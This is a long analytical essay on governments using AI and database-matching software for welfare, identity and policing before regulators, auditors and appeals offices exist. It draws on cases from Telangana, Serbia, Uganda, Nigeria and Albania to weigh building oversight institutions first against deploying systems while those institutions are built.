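# Government use of AI before oversight institutions are in place

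## The missing institutions and the size of the gap

Governments use software to determine who qualifies for benefits, verify people's identities, and identify suspects. Some of this software is artificial intelligence that learns patterns from data, and some is much simpler. Many of the states that use it have no regulator with the power to inspect it, no auditor who knows how to test it, and no office that can overturn a wrong result. The *oversight gap* is the extent to which a state uses AI systems that it cannot examine, correct or stop. Governments, development agencies and rights organisations disagree about how much of that gap a state has to close before it starts using a system.

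Bismillah Bee is a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana. Official records list her family as below the poverty line, which entitled it to rice at one rupee a kilogram, against about 40 on the market. In 2021 the state rejected her application for a food card because it said her husband owned a car, though he pulled a rickshaw and was dying of cancer. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), reported with Al Jazeera, traces the mistake to Samagra Vedika, software that combines records from as many as 30 government databases into one profile per resident. The software had confused her husband, Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

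An official still made the decision. Telangana told its officials to look up the software's result first, and let them depart from it if they gave reasons and evidence. With help from a local non-profit, Bee found the car's registration number and then its real owner. The officials agreed that the match was wrong but still refused her, now claiming that the family earned too much, which was also untrue. When the story came out in January 2024, she had gone without rations for more than seven years.

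### What counts as government AI

Samagra Vedika mostly looks up names, which some people may not consider artificial intelligence. Amnesty International (2024) studied the technique behind it, entity resolution, which finds records that belong to the same person across different databases. Engineers first clean the records and discard pairs that cannot match. A model then compares the remaining pairs on details such as name, address and date of birth, and scores how likely each pair is to describe one person. Finally, the system groups the records that appear to belong together. Exact comparison would miss matches because clerks spell the same name differently in different registers. Scoring allows for these differences, but it sometimes matches records of different people. Amnesty never saw the code, so this describes the general method, and Telangana's system may differ in detail.

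Government AI here covers database matching of this sort and three other kinds of tool. Regression formulas add up weighted facts about a household to estimate something the state cannot observe. The usual example is the *proxy means test*, which estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as roof material. Kenya sets health insurance premiums with a formula of this kind. Face recognition compares a photograph with a stored image. Chatbots answer the public's questions. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how 135 countries govern AI, describes a chatbot in the Dominican Republic that gives women facing violence a first point of contact and directs them to shelters and legal support.

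Counting regression as AI is a choice, and lawyers disagree about it. The EU's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside that definition, in a paragraph about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that regression is exempt only in that context, and that the Act still covers a regression used to judge who is eligible for public assistance. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

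Canada avoids the argument by regulating the decision. Its federal directive on automated decisions covers everything from fixed rules and regression to neural networks. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* says the aim was to regulate the automation of a type of decision, whatever the technology. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the rules apply to any system that "makes or supports" a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This test is more useful for oversight because a family that loses its rice is no better off if the formula was simple. The word "supports" also covers cases like Bee's, where a human signs off on what the software found.

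Welfare, identity and policing deserve the most attention because people cannot opt out of them. Someone who dislikes one bank's credit scoring can try another bank, but Telangana has only one office that issues food cards, and people cannot choose whether police treat them as suspects. A *digital ID* is a state system that verifies who someone is using a number, a database record and often a scan of their fingerprints, iris or face. Once a government requires it for a service, anyone who refuses the ID loses the service. India's Anganwadi centres hand out food to pregnant women and new mothers, who must now pass a face scan to get it. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a health worker repeatedly trying to get a match while the queue grows, and women leaving without food because the software does not recognise their changing faces.

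The three fields also share their tools. Samagra Vedika began in 2016 as a way for the Hyderabad police to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food cards the same year and had extended it to most of its welfare schemes by 2018.

### Five institutions, and when each one acts

The laws and bodies that control how a state uses data and software make up its *digital governance infrastructure*. Its five parts apply at different stages of a system's life.

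The legal basis comes before anyone writes or buys software. In it, legislators set out which agency may collect and combine which data, for what purpose, and who is responsible for the outcome. Without such a law, a system's purpose can change without anyone outside the agency noticing, because no document ever set the original purpose. A law of this sort would bring into the open changes like Samagra Vedika's move from police work to food rations. Its wording also matters. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, as Adams and colleagues describe it, lets people contest "solely automated" decisions. That right would be of little help to Bee, because an official made the final decision in her case, however much that official relied on the software.

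A *data protection authority* is the public body that enforces the law on personal data, ideally against the government as well as companies. It can step in while engineers are still choosing the data and keep inspecting for as long as the system runs. Its most useful document before launch is the *impact assessment*, a written study of the harm a system could do and how the agency will limit it. Canadian departments must complete one that assigns the project one of four impact levels, with heavier safeguards at the higher levels. They must publish the assessment and revise it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. But departments fill in the form themselves, and an authority can provide a reader with no stake in the project. Without such a reader, bad links between databases go unnoticed,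 as with the record that joined two men named Ali in a system that no outsider had the right to open.

Procurement rules apply when the state signs the contract, and anything the contract leaves out is very hard to obtain later. Telangana held an open tender, but when reporters requested the source code and data formats under India's freedom of information law, the state's IT department refused, saying that the company, Posidex Technologies, had "rights over" them. A tender that settles price and supplier can still leave the government unable, or unwilling, to show how it makes its decisions. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee Study* (2026) that authority can shift in this way from public institutions to private vendors, whose updates and incentives are beyond domestic oversight.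 It wants states to refuse contracts to vendors whose systems nobody can audit, make vendors liable for automated outcomes, and require that local staff be able to maintain critical systems. A few governments already ask for part of this. Australia's framework calls for proof of performance testing and for suppliers to transfer knowledge to the government, to keep the agency from being locked in.

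The fourth part is the *supreme audit institution*, the national auditor of public spending and performance, such as an auditor-general. Once a system has produced results, the auditor can check whether they match what the ministry promised. Without one, only those who run or sell the system know its error rate. Telangana's government said its system wrongly matched people to cars and houses in under 5% of cases, and Posidex advertised savings of a few hundred crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). Neither published data that anyone could check. An *algorithmic audit* is narrower. It is an independent examination of one system's data, behaviour or effects that produces documented findings. Amnesty International spent about a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika but could not finish because it lacked access to the software. Published audits cover only a small share of known systems.

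The last institution is *redress*, a way for a person to get a decision explained, reviewed and corrected. It acts after the harm, one person at a time, and depends on that person knowing that a decision was made. Between 2014 and 2019, the Indian state of Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. In Haryana, another Indian state, the authorities recorded a man named Dhuli Chand as dead. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reported that he got his pension back after he staged a mock wedding procession and met a local politician. Over three years, Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows because it had recorded them as dead, but several thousand of them were alive.

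A working appeals office would have helped those people. It would also have received several thousand complaints with the same cause, which is how an agency finds out that the fault lies in the system. Correcting individual cases does not reveal this. Telangana later used the same technology for its next round of ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

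### Two kinds of error

Arguments about these systems soon turn to error rates, which are easy to misread. *Exclusion error* is the share of people entitled to something whom the system leaves out, and *inclusion error* is the share of people not entitled to it whom the system lets in.

Suppose ten households apply for a food card and four of them qualify. The system approves three that qualify and one that does not. Its exclusion error is 25%, because it missed one of the four entitled households, and its inclusion error is about 17%, because it approved one of the six others. (Some welfare researchers divide by the number of recipients instead, which would make the inclusion error 25%.) If the ministry then tightens the criteria and the system approves only two households, both entitled, inclusion error drops to zero but exclusion error doubles to 50%. Both versions judged eight of the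 ten households correctly, so a minister could announce 80% accuracy in either case without telling the public how many entitled households were refused.

Governments have some reason to prefer the strict version. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, told the reporters in Telangana that such systems cost money and that a state has to find enough fraud to justify the expense. This gives states an incentive to catch more ineligible claimants, which also means turning away more eligible ones.

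Telangana is one of the few places where there has been an outside check on this. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to conduct field checks of all the roughly 1.9 million cards it had cancelled since 2016, and the judges said it should have been more cautious, The News Minute reported. By July the state had received 491,899 applications for a recheck and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471, or 7.5%. According to the Pulitzer Center article, this means that officials wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards.

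The evidence is a little weaker than that, because the 7.5% is the share of rechecked households that turned out to qualify, which differs from the exclusion error. (In the strict version of the example above, the system turns away eight households and two of them qualify, which makes 25%, while the exclusion error is 50%.) Calculating Telangana's exclusion error would require knowing how many households in the state were entitled to a card, including those that never applied. The 7.5% also leaves out everyone who did not come forward, and some of the families approved in 2022 may have become eligible only after their cancellation. Still, it comes from home visits, whereas the government published no evidence for its own figure of under 5%.

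The recheck cannot show how often the old system made errors. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in Telangana's IT department, defended the software by saying that in-person inspection had depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption. He may be right, and a fair judgment of Samagra Vedika would need the same ten-household calculation for the inspectors it replaced.

### How large the gap is

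Adams and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of what states have in place. Researchers in 135 countries used public documents to answer up to 382 questions about laws, policies, government activity and civil society, and a separate team reviewed their answers. The sample consists of countries where the project could recruit a suitable researcher. Each country receives a score out of 100, with 60% based on AI policy, 30% on background conditions such as the rule of law and data protection, and 10% on the involvement of civil society organisations.

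The mean score is about 35. Countries in the Global North average 55, and those in the *Global South* (developing economies, as classified by the United Nations) average 27. Of the 135 countries, 128 show some form of commitment to responsible AI, but evidence of implementation is less common. Where a country had a framework on a given topic, the researchers found such evidence in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South.

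Even the 55% figure overstates oversight, because a training workshop counts as implementation. Workshops and training courses were the most common activity, found in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body as part of implementing an AI framework, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The figure of 28 excludes countries with a good privacy regulator but no AI framework, so it is not a count of data protection authorities.

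Governments are least likely to have frameworks covering their own use of AI. In the survey, 58% of countries had a framework on AI transparency, but only 18% had one requiring the state to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any topic. Frameworks for buying AI fairly and accountably existed in 26% of countries, compared with 49% for impact assessments and 43% for redress. None of the 39 African countries surveyed had a disclosure framework, and four had one on procurement. These frameworks include strategies and guidelines that citizens could not enforce. Across all topics, 78% of the cases in the Global South were non-binding, against 42% in the North, so it seems safest to treat all these percentages as upper limits.

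Why the South lags is disputed, even in the survey's two forewords. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, points to a lack of money, infrastructure, technical staff and bargaining power, and calls the implementation gap in many places a development gap. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, thinks the main reason is not capacity but dependence. These governments have to regulate technologies that they rely on and cannot yet replace, so they avoid binding rules. If Dhar is right, training regulators will close only part of the gap.

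The researchers also found credible reports that governments in 35 countries used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democratic governance, a category modelled on the EU's AI Act. More than half involved mass biometric surveillance, such as face recognition in public spaces. The count of 35 is the least reliable of the survey's headline numbers, because it includes only countries where somebody has discovered and reported such uses. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands are among the 35, while Afghanistan and Turkmenistan, which the survey also covers, are not.

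Adams and colleagues acknowledge this detection bias, which affects the scores because each documented type of misuse, up to four, lowers a country's total. The Netherlands has the highest average in the survey before that deduction, about 77, but loses a tenth of it for four documented types and ends up fifth. The count doesn't show whether the Dutch state misuses AI more than most or people in the Netherlands have better means of catching it.

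All of the figures rest on evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, so they miss any law or agency that came later. A national score may also be a poor guide to what reaches a particular home. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) makes this point about the scores that development banks and UN agencies use to rate countries on cybersecurity. A country can have a data protection law, a strategy and a regulator, and a household there may still be unable to name the office that would take its complaint. The paper's fieldwork concerned smart-home devices in Jordan, but the objection also applies here. India, for example, scores 42, above the world average, but Bee still had to find the car's owner herself.

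People who accept these figures draw three different conclusions. Some hold that a state should have a working law, regulator, auditor and appeals process before it lets software help decide on benefits, identity or suspects. Others would deploy now and build the institutions along the way, since delay harms poor people and paper systems also fail. A third group would let a system start once it meets a short list of safeguards, and build the remaining institutions later.

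Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether people benefit from systems introduced early and whether a test before launch would have caught errors like the one that made Bee lose her rice. The first group has to show that strong institutions prevent harm. The second has to show that a government can still add safeguards once an agency depends on a system. For the third, the hard questions are who does the checking in a country without a regulator and whether a poor state can afford even the short list.

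## The case for building institutions first

In October 2019 Philip Alston, an independent expert serving as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned member states about what he called the digital welfare state. His report, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), drew on about 60 submissions from governments, campaigners and academics, and concluded that countries risked "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (2022), from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ) at New York University's law school, where Alston teaches, criticises the World Bank for promoting a model of digital ID based on India's. Amnesty International and Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns against surveillance, make similar arguments.

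Read strictly, Alston's arguments imply that a state must finish building every oversight institution before it uses any AI system, though he never writes this. The dispute is over this strict reading, since almost nobody objects to oversight itself.

### A law before the system

According to Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024), a state may interfere with someone's privacy only if the interference is legal, necessary and proportionate. Combining a claimant's bank, tax and property records is an interference. It is legal only if a rule allowing it existed before the state acted. It is necessary only if it serves an aim that the state could not reach with less intrusion, and proportionate only if the gain justifies the intrusion. The last two tests require a stated aim, and the state commits itself to one in law. An agency that builds a system first and asks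 parliament for authority afterwards can choose whichever aim suits the software it already has.

Alston found many programmes that skipped this step. In 2009 India began Aadhaar, an ID number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, without a legal framework. By 2019 it covered more than 1.2 billion people. The Dutch government at first ran SyRI, a system for scoring the risk of welfare fraud, without a legal basis, and a court later struck it down. Alston also heard of ministers who took crucial decisions to go digital without consulting anyone, and of officials who treated the change as an administrative matter. In those cases the legislature never debated the system, and the public had no chance to object to its design.

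### People who cannot refuse

Welfare programmes impose conditions on poor people that, Alston writes, "would never be accepted" if governments tried them on the better-off. Claimants cannot opt out, so they give up their privacy to get social security. The agency can then mistake near-universal enrolment for consent.

Mistakes also do more harm to these people. Privacy International's *Exclusion by design* describes an 81-year-old Ugandan woman whose national ID card gave her year of birth as 1979 instead of 1939. Uganda's old-age grant was for people over 80 and later for people over 60, so her card made her decades too young to qualify. Correcting a card costs 50,000 shillings, about 14 dollars, and applicants pay even if the mistake was not theirs.

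Compensation cannot make up for some losses. Australia refunded hundreds of millions of dollars that an automated scheme had unlawfully collected from benefit recipients, and cancelled about a billion more in false debts. It could do that because most of what it had taken was money. Nobody can give back meals that a family missed years ago, so this argument emphasizes catching errors before launch.

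Victoria Adelmant of CHRGJ thinks the least protected people may also get the tools other countries reject. Chile's Childhood Alert System scores how likely a child is to suffer abuse or drop out of school. It uses databases about families on public programmes so, as its developers acknowledged, it is worse at spotting richer children at risk. New Zealand's social development minister had stopped an earlier model by the same research team on ethical grounds. Adelmant suggests that Chile's weaker institutions made it an easier target. The evidence that the developers chose Chile for this reason is thin. They wrote that Chileans would accept the system more easily because they were used to the state processing their data to target benefits. This shows they expected little resistance, but they may not have considered how strong Chile's regulators were.

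### An agency that checks itself

An agency that buys software to save money has little reason to look for the people it wrongly turns away, because its accounts show each wrongful refusal as a saving until the person complains, whereas a payment to someone ineligible shows up as a loss. Alston found that governments often go digital without a serious cost-benefit analysis, and that the analyses they do carry out consider only finances and leave out dignity, autonomy and privacy.

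In 2014 the Canadian province of Ontario automated decisions on who qualified for social assistance. Caseworkers reportedly used subterfuge to make sure the new software treated claimants fairly. Their workarounds helped those claimants but probably also kept some errors out of the official records. In 2015 the province's auditor-general reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility and payments, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars.

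Funders can have the same conflict of interest. The World Bank advises governments on digital ID and also lends them money to build it. Access Now's *World Bank and its donors must protect human rights* is an open letter to the Bank from rights groups and academics. They ask for independent experts to assess ID systems before, during and after launch, without the involvement of the Bank's own ID team. According to Trust Over IP, a digital identity organisation, the letter dates from September 2022 and had the backing of 74 civil society groups.

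Agencies do sometimes correct themselves. Sweden's employment service reversed a system in 2018 after problems that had probably made as many as 15% of its decisions wrong. But an error rate that high is hard to miss, while a system that wrongly refuses one person in a hundred could run for years before anyone inside the agency looked into it.

### What a state cannot easily undo

The fourth argument is that agencies become locked in to AI systems. The longer an agency uses a system, the more it costs to abandon, so conditions are cheapest to impose before launch.

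In 2012 South Africa's social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services to pay grants, which now go to about a third of the population. The company collected recipients' fingerprints and issued them debit cards linked to bank accounts. Disputes followed over the tender, the company's fees, deductions from people's grants and the handling of their data. The agency did not switch to the Post Office until 2018, and the changeover raised doubts about whether people would get their money.

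Data can outlast any contract. Governments often promise to keep databases separate, but Alston calls such guarantees "largely illusory" because a new government or a real or imagined emergency is enough to join them. Privacy International reports that some ethnic Somali Kenyans are now virtually stateless because biometric databases listed them as refugees decades ago.

Staff also get used to a system and stop doing the checks it replaced. Amnesty International uses the term *algorithmic imprint* for effects that continue after an agency withdraws a system.

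Lock-in is a good reason for caution but a weaker reason to wait for oversight institutions. A short contract with an exit clause and state ownership of the data would have eased South Africa's problem, and the agency could have negotiated those terms without a regulator. Contract terms help much less once several agencies hold copies of the same fingerprints, so lock-in is a stronger reason to wait with identity databases than with payment systems.

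### An appeal that nobody can answer

Bogdan, a father of four young children in Serbia, tried to renew his family's social assistance in March 2023. Social workers told him he had too much money in his bank account, 90,000 dinars (about 770 euros), but he had no bank account. Amnesty International, which interviewed him, reports that the office could not tell him anything about the account and said he had to get paperwork proving the information wrong.

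The figure came from the Social Card registry, which collects claimants' data from government databases and flags cases for a social worker to review. The social worker formally makes the decision, but some told Amnesty that it was technically impossible to override a notification, and others feared punishment for using their discretion because the ministry could now monitor everything they did. Claimants often heard that "the new system from Belgrade" had decided. When Amnesty asked how the registry worked, the ministry refused to explain, citing intellectual property.

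Serbia had passed a law on the registry before any of this happened, which suggests that a statute alone is not enough. For an appeal to work, the claimant has to know which record counted against him, and an official has to be able to examine and correct it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove a negative, as Bogdan did. Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can, and Human Rights Watch found that this was true of many applicants to a cash programme in Jordan.

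Politicians find the lack of oversight convenient. In *The ghost in the bureaucracy*, a commentary in the South African press, Moloto (2026) writes that African governments "routinely blame the software" when an automated system denies someone a grant.

A single wrong refusal that nobody can explain is already a failure of redress, so a system's error rate is the wrong measure of this problem. The remedy is fairly modest, since a ministry could give its staff the power to override the software and the information to explain its decisions without needing a national regulator.

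### What the position asks for, and in what order

Neither Alston nor Amnesty sets out a sequence, but one follows from their demands, because most of the steps depend on an earlier one.

1. The legislature passes a law that names the agency, the purpose and the data it may combine. Alston wants governments to consider openly why, for whom, when and how they go digital, so the debate has to be able to end in a no.
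2. The state sets up an authority that is independent of the ministry and can stop a project, in time for it to read the impact assessment.
3. The agency assesses the likely harm together with independent experts and the people who will have to use the system. Amnesty wants this assessment to be binding and to continue through design, use and retirement. If the system could harm human rights and nobody can effectively prevent it, Amnesty says, "it must never be deployed".
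4. The agency signs a contract, and the supplier's trade secrets do not excuse it from explaining how the system affects people.
5. The agency publishes the criteria and the appeal route, and tries that route on real cases.
6. The system starts. Alston insists that people must always have a genuine non-digital option, and Amnesty wants the state to withdraw any system that turns out to cause harm.

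The fifth step's trial of the appeal route goes further than Alston or Amnesty, but Uganda's experience is a good reason for it. Under a 2015 law, people there were supposed to receive their ID cards within three months of registering. When the rights group Unwanted Witness surveyed applicants in early 2020, 5% had received theirs in time and 88% were still waiting after more than six months. A short trial would have shown that the office issuing the cards could not meet that deadline.

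### Pausing and refusing

Some of these critics want governments to wait, and others think certain uses should never go ahead. In a 2022 letter to the World Bank, signatories including Alston and Privacy International mainly called for a moratorium on the Bank requiring or funding new or revised ID systems until someone has reviewed the existing evidence and published the findings. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) and two other groups told Alston in a joint submission that digital technologies "can have a role to play" in delivering benefits. Alston would like governments to use them to raise poor people's living standards.

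The moratorium has a gap, because a published review would end it even if the borrowing countries still had no regulator. The signatories partly deal with this by asking funders to turn down countries where the risks are too high or safeguards are impossible.

Privacy International opposes ever making an ID a condition of receiving benefits. Fingerprints fade with age and manual work, so some people will fail a fingerprint scan however good the regulator is. CHRGJ's *The World Bank and co. may be paving a ‘Digital Road’* (2022) asks governments not to rush, but also calls for dangerous ID systems to be "stopped altogether" where human rights require it. Campaigners who want to ban police face recognition make much the same argument.

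People who want a pause have to say what would end it, while rejecting a use altogether requires showing that the harm would persist under good oversight. Privacy International can show this for faded fingerprints. It is harder to show for the wrong birth year on the Ugandan woman's card, which a competent office could correct in an afternoon.

### Objections

Waiting for oversight institutions can also harm people. Alston cites figures showing that 502 million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 357 million in South Asia have no official identification, and he accepts that people need a verifiable identity to apply for benefits and to appeal when an agency refuses them. CHRGJ replies that the benefits of digital ID "remain ill-defined and poorly documented". A state can also register births and issue paper cards without a biometric database, so it can help people before the software is in place.

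That reply works well against systems whose main job is to remove people from a list. It works less well where a state has no usable list of poor households and software could find people whom officials have missed. Alston's report is a poor guide to which effect is larger, because he deliberately concentrates on the risks. He thinks the benefits already have "a great many cheerleaders".

Another objection is that institutions can exist on paper and change nothing. India's Supreme Court ordered in 2015 that nobody should need Aadhaar to receive benefits, but central and state governments kept requiring it. In Kenya, officials continued extra checks on minorities applying for identity cards after a court ruled against the checks. This is a serious problem for anyone who measures readiness by counting laws and agencies. But even a weak system of redress can sometimes produce results. Uganda's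 health ministry at first required a national ID card for Covid vaccination, then accepted other documents after rights groups took legal action. Supporters of building institutions first can answer that they always meant institutions that work, although that standard is harder to meet.

The hardest objection to the higher bar is that some states may never clear it. Ontario had an auditor-general and Australia had courts and an ombudsman, yet both launched systems that made expensive mistakes. If readiness means being able to prevent such failures, it isn't clear that any country is ready. The signatories of the 2022 letter accept part of this and say that funders should decline to support ID systems in some places. Their position is consistent, but it leaves people there with whatever paper system they have for as long as their government stays weak or unwilling. A government with its own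 money can also go ahead without the funder, which has then given up its chance to insist on conditions.

Advocates of building institutions first could soften the rule by judging readiness separately for each use. A state might need the whole sequence before it lets software cancel ration cards, but much less before it puts a chatbot that gives office opening hours on a website. Amnesty tells states to weigh each deployment against its risks, which would allow this approach, but it also wants a binding assessment for every automated decision system in the public sector.

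## The case for deploying while institutions are built

The case for governments deploying AI now starts from the fact that waiting for a regulator also harms people. Its supporters include ministers in Nigeria and Albania, and advocates of *digital public infrastructure*, meaning shared state systems for identity, payments and data that many services can use. The Tony Blair Institute, which has worked with leaders in more than 45 countries, supports parts of the same case in *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). Development agencies partly support it too, since they fund and advise on many of these systems while also asking for safeguards. Few of these supporters would do without oversight, but they think a state can build it while the systems run, and may build it better that way.

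### What waiting costs

Many poor people deal with an official who wants a bribe, or with none at all because nobody ever came to register them, yet critics of government software tend to compare it with a fair official who has time to listen. Telangana's IT department defended its ration-card software on these grounds. The people who enter data for such software can still take bribes, even though the software cannot.

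If the existing system is bad, every month of delay harms people. Suppose 100,000 households are entitled to a monthly grant and the paper system misses 30% of them. The ministry has software that would miss only 20%, but a working regulator and appeals office are two years away. If the ministry waits, 10,000 more households miss the grant each month, which adds up to 240,000 lost payments over the two years. Those households are unlikely to file complaints, because nothing about their situation has changed.

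Now suppose the software is worse than the paper system and misses 45%. If the ministry launches it today and nobody stops it until the regulator arrives, another 15,000 households lose their grant, a total of 360,000 payments. Waiting avoids this loss if the regulator would have caught the fault before launch. A ministry that cares only about the total number of payments should therefore launch now if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the software is better than the paper system.

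That threshold drops if someone can notice a bad system and switch it off after six months. The loss from bad software is then 90,000 payments, and the ministry needs only about a 27% chance that the software is good. If the regulator is ten years away, the required chance falls to about 7%. This is the strongest argument against strictly requiring institutions first, since some countries could wait a very long time for them. The Tony Blair Institute lists a shortage of skilled staff, made worse by emigration, among the main obstacles to regulation in the Global South.

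But the low thresholds apply only if someone can spot the fault and stop the system. Otherwise the ministry still needs 60%, however long the wait, because a longer wait also gives bad software more time to do damage. The case for deploying early therefore depends on having at least some of the planned oversight in place from the start.

The calculation also counts a grant that a family never had as equal to one that it lost, though a family that loses a grant may already have borrowed against it. A minister also can't use the calculation to find out which kind of software is on offer, because only trials that compare a system with the officials it replaces can show that.

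### Learning from systems in use

The Tony Blair Institute warns that a government's failure to make rules for AI "should not be considered a neutral stance". The reasoning applies equally well to a government's failure to use AI.

The institute also argues that countries cannot copy each other's AI rules, because risks differ by country and countries that buy AI have different interests from those that make it. In early 2025 Antigua and Barbuda, a country of about 100,000 people, was studying the EU's AI Act as a possible model. The Act relies on each country having officials who can inspect high-risk products. Many AI systems also handle local languages badly, so a product could pass a test designed for English and still fail a large share of the people who have to use it. A government that has watched a system run in its own offices is more likely to know about such failures.

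Nigeria offers some support for the idea that regulators learn from real systems. Its 2023 data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), an analysis by Glory Chidera Madueke, cites the country's data protection commission, which reported in 2024 that many organisations seemed to ignore the requirement to involve a real human. The commission called this practice "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also strongly suspected that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason. Nobody could have learned this from the text of the law. But the commission only suspected the refusals, and Madueke thinks the government should investigate them.

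Demand for oversight also often comes after a system is in use. India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of Telangana's cancelled ration cards because the state had cancelled so many, and few judges would have taken an interest in the software before that. The order came six years after the first cancellations, and households that lost their cards could go without rationed rice in the meantime.

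The claim that oversight deters investment is weaker. In 2024 India told technology companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, and withdrew the requirement after the industry objected, but that rule applied to private products. A law that makes a welfare ministry publish how it selects claimants puts no burden on a start-up unless the start-up sells to the ministry. The Tony Blair Institute itself says that businesses need some regulatory certainty, and cites studies in which countries with stronger contract enforcement attract more foreign investment. Investors seem to dislike unpredictable rules, but a government can write oversight rules that are predictable.

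### General-purpose AI enters public services

Governments can now start using AI much faster than older software, because a ministry no longer has to commission a program for each task. It can build a chatbot on a *general-purpose model*, which a company has already trained to handle many tasks, before parliament has debated its use.

Nigeria did this in May 2026 with GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that answers questions about government services. TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) calls it one of the country's biggest public-sector AI projects so far. The communications ministry, FMCIDE, launched it with the American company Meta, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, and a local developer, Publica AI. People can use it on the web in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Publica AI built it on Meta's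 Llama models, which anyone can download, so a developer can run them on its own servers without sending people's questions to Meta.

FMCIDE did not say in its announcement where GovGuide runs, who keeps the recordings of people's voices, or whether anyone had measured how often its answers are right. Meta's head of public policy there, Sade Dada, said GovGuide would help rural users and people who read poorly. These users may gain the most from a service that talks, but they are also the least able to check its answers against a government website.

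The best defence of GovGuide is that little is at stake, because it gives people information but makes no decisions. A wrong answer might send someone on a day's trip to the wrong office. Starting with such a tool is sensible, but Nigeria's plans go much further. According to allAfrica, the national IT agency's roadmap proposes AI that drafts regulations and software agents that coordinate work across departments. The same agency must approve public bodies' IT projects, so it both promotes the technology and checks it.

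Madueke wants contracts that let the government inspect the systems it buys, and public employees who can test them. Doing business with a company makes this harder, but it need not stop the government from enforcing the law against that company. In July 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million for taking Nigerian users' data without authorisation. Less than two years later, another part of the government launched a chatbot with Meta.

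Britain has stronger institutions, but its agreements with AI companies still leave gaps. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes a deal with OpenAI and a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, both meant to improve public services. Officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than procurement because they intend to scale up the tools, not just use them off the shelf. This matters because buyers normally secure the right to inspect a system through procurement, while memoranda of understanding are usually not binding. Privacy International complains that the public cannot tell how the models behind these services store and process people's data.

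Brazil tested the chatbot on its government portal, GOV.BR, internally and then with a group of students before launching it on a large scale. Its developers told the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, that their main worry was wrong or confusing answers caused by flaws in the chatbot's knowledge base. They now follow its effects through usage data and measures of how many queries it resolves, though those measures can miss a person who leaves satisfied with a wrong answer. The developers also listed clear definitions of success among the lessons they had learned, and they would have been better off with those before the pilot. Still, this was a reasonable way to learn by doing, because the early users were few and the chatbot was not deciding who would get a benefit.

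### Albania's virtual minister

A bolder version of the argument is that AI can do the work of an institution the state lacks. Albania has come closest to testing it. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI bot with a woman's face and voice. According to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*, Diella was to "manage and award" all public tenders, and its supposed advantage was that nobody could bribe or threaten it. The government gave no details of human oversight. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption", AP reported.

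Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital infrastructure, developed it with Microsoft. Five months after the appointment, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. That same month, Diella won an innovation award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, ahead of more than 1,500 other submissions.

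In December 2025 a court placed senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI minister, Diella, under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises findings by journalists at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the director and deputy director, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. In November, Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported that investigators were also looking into suspected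 bribes to a former head of state intelligence.

Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If that is true, an incorruptible program for scoring bids would have made little difference, because the threat was aimed at a bidder's appeals. Whoever runs the program can also change its instructions or data, and the officials who allegedly rigged tenders ran the agency that would have run Diella.

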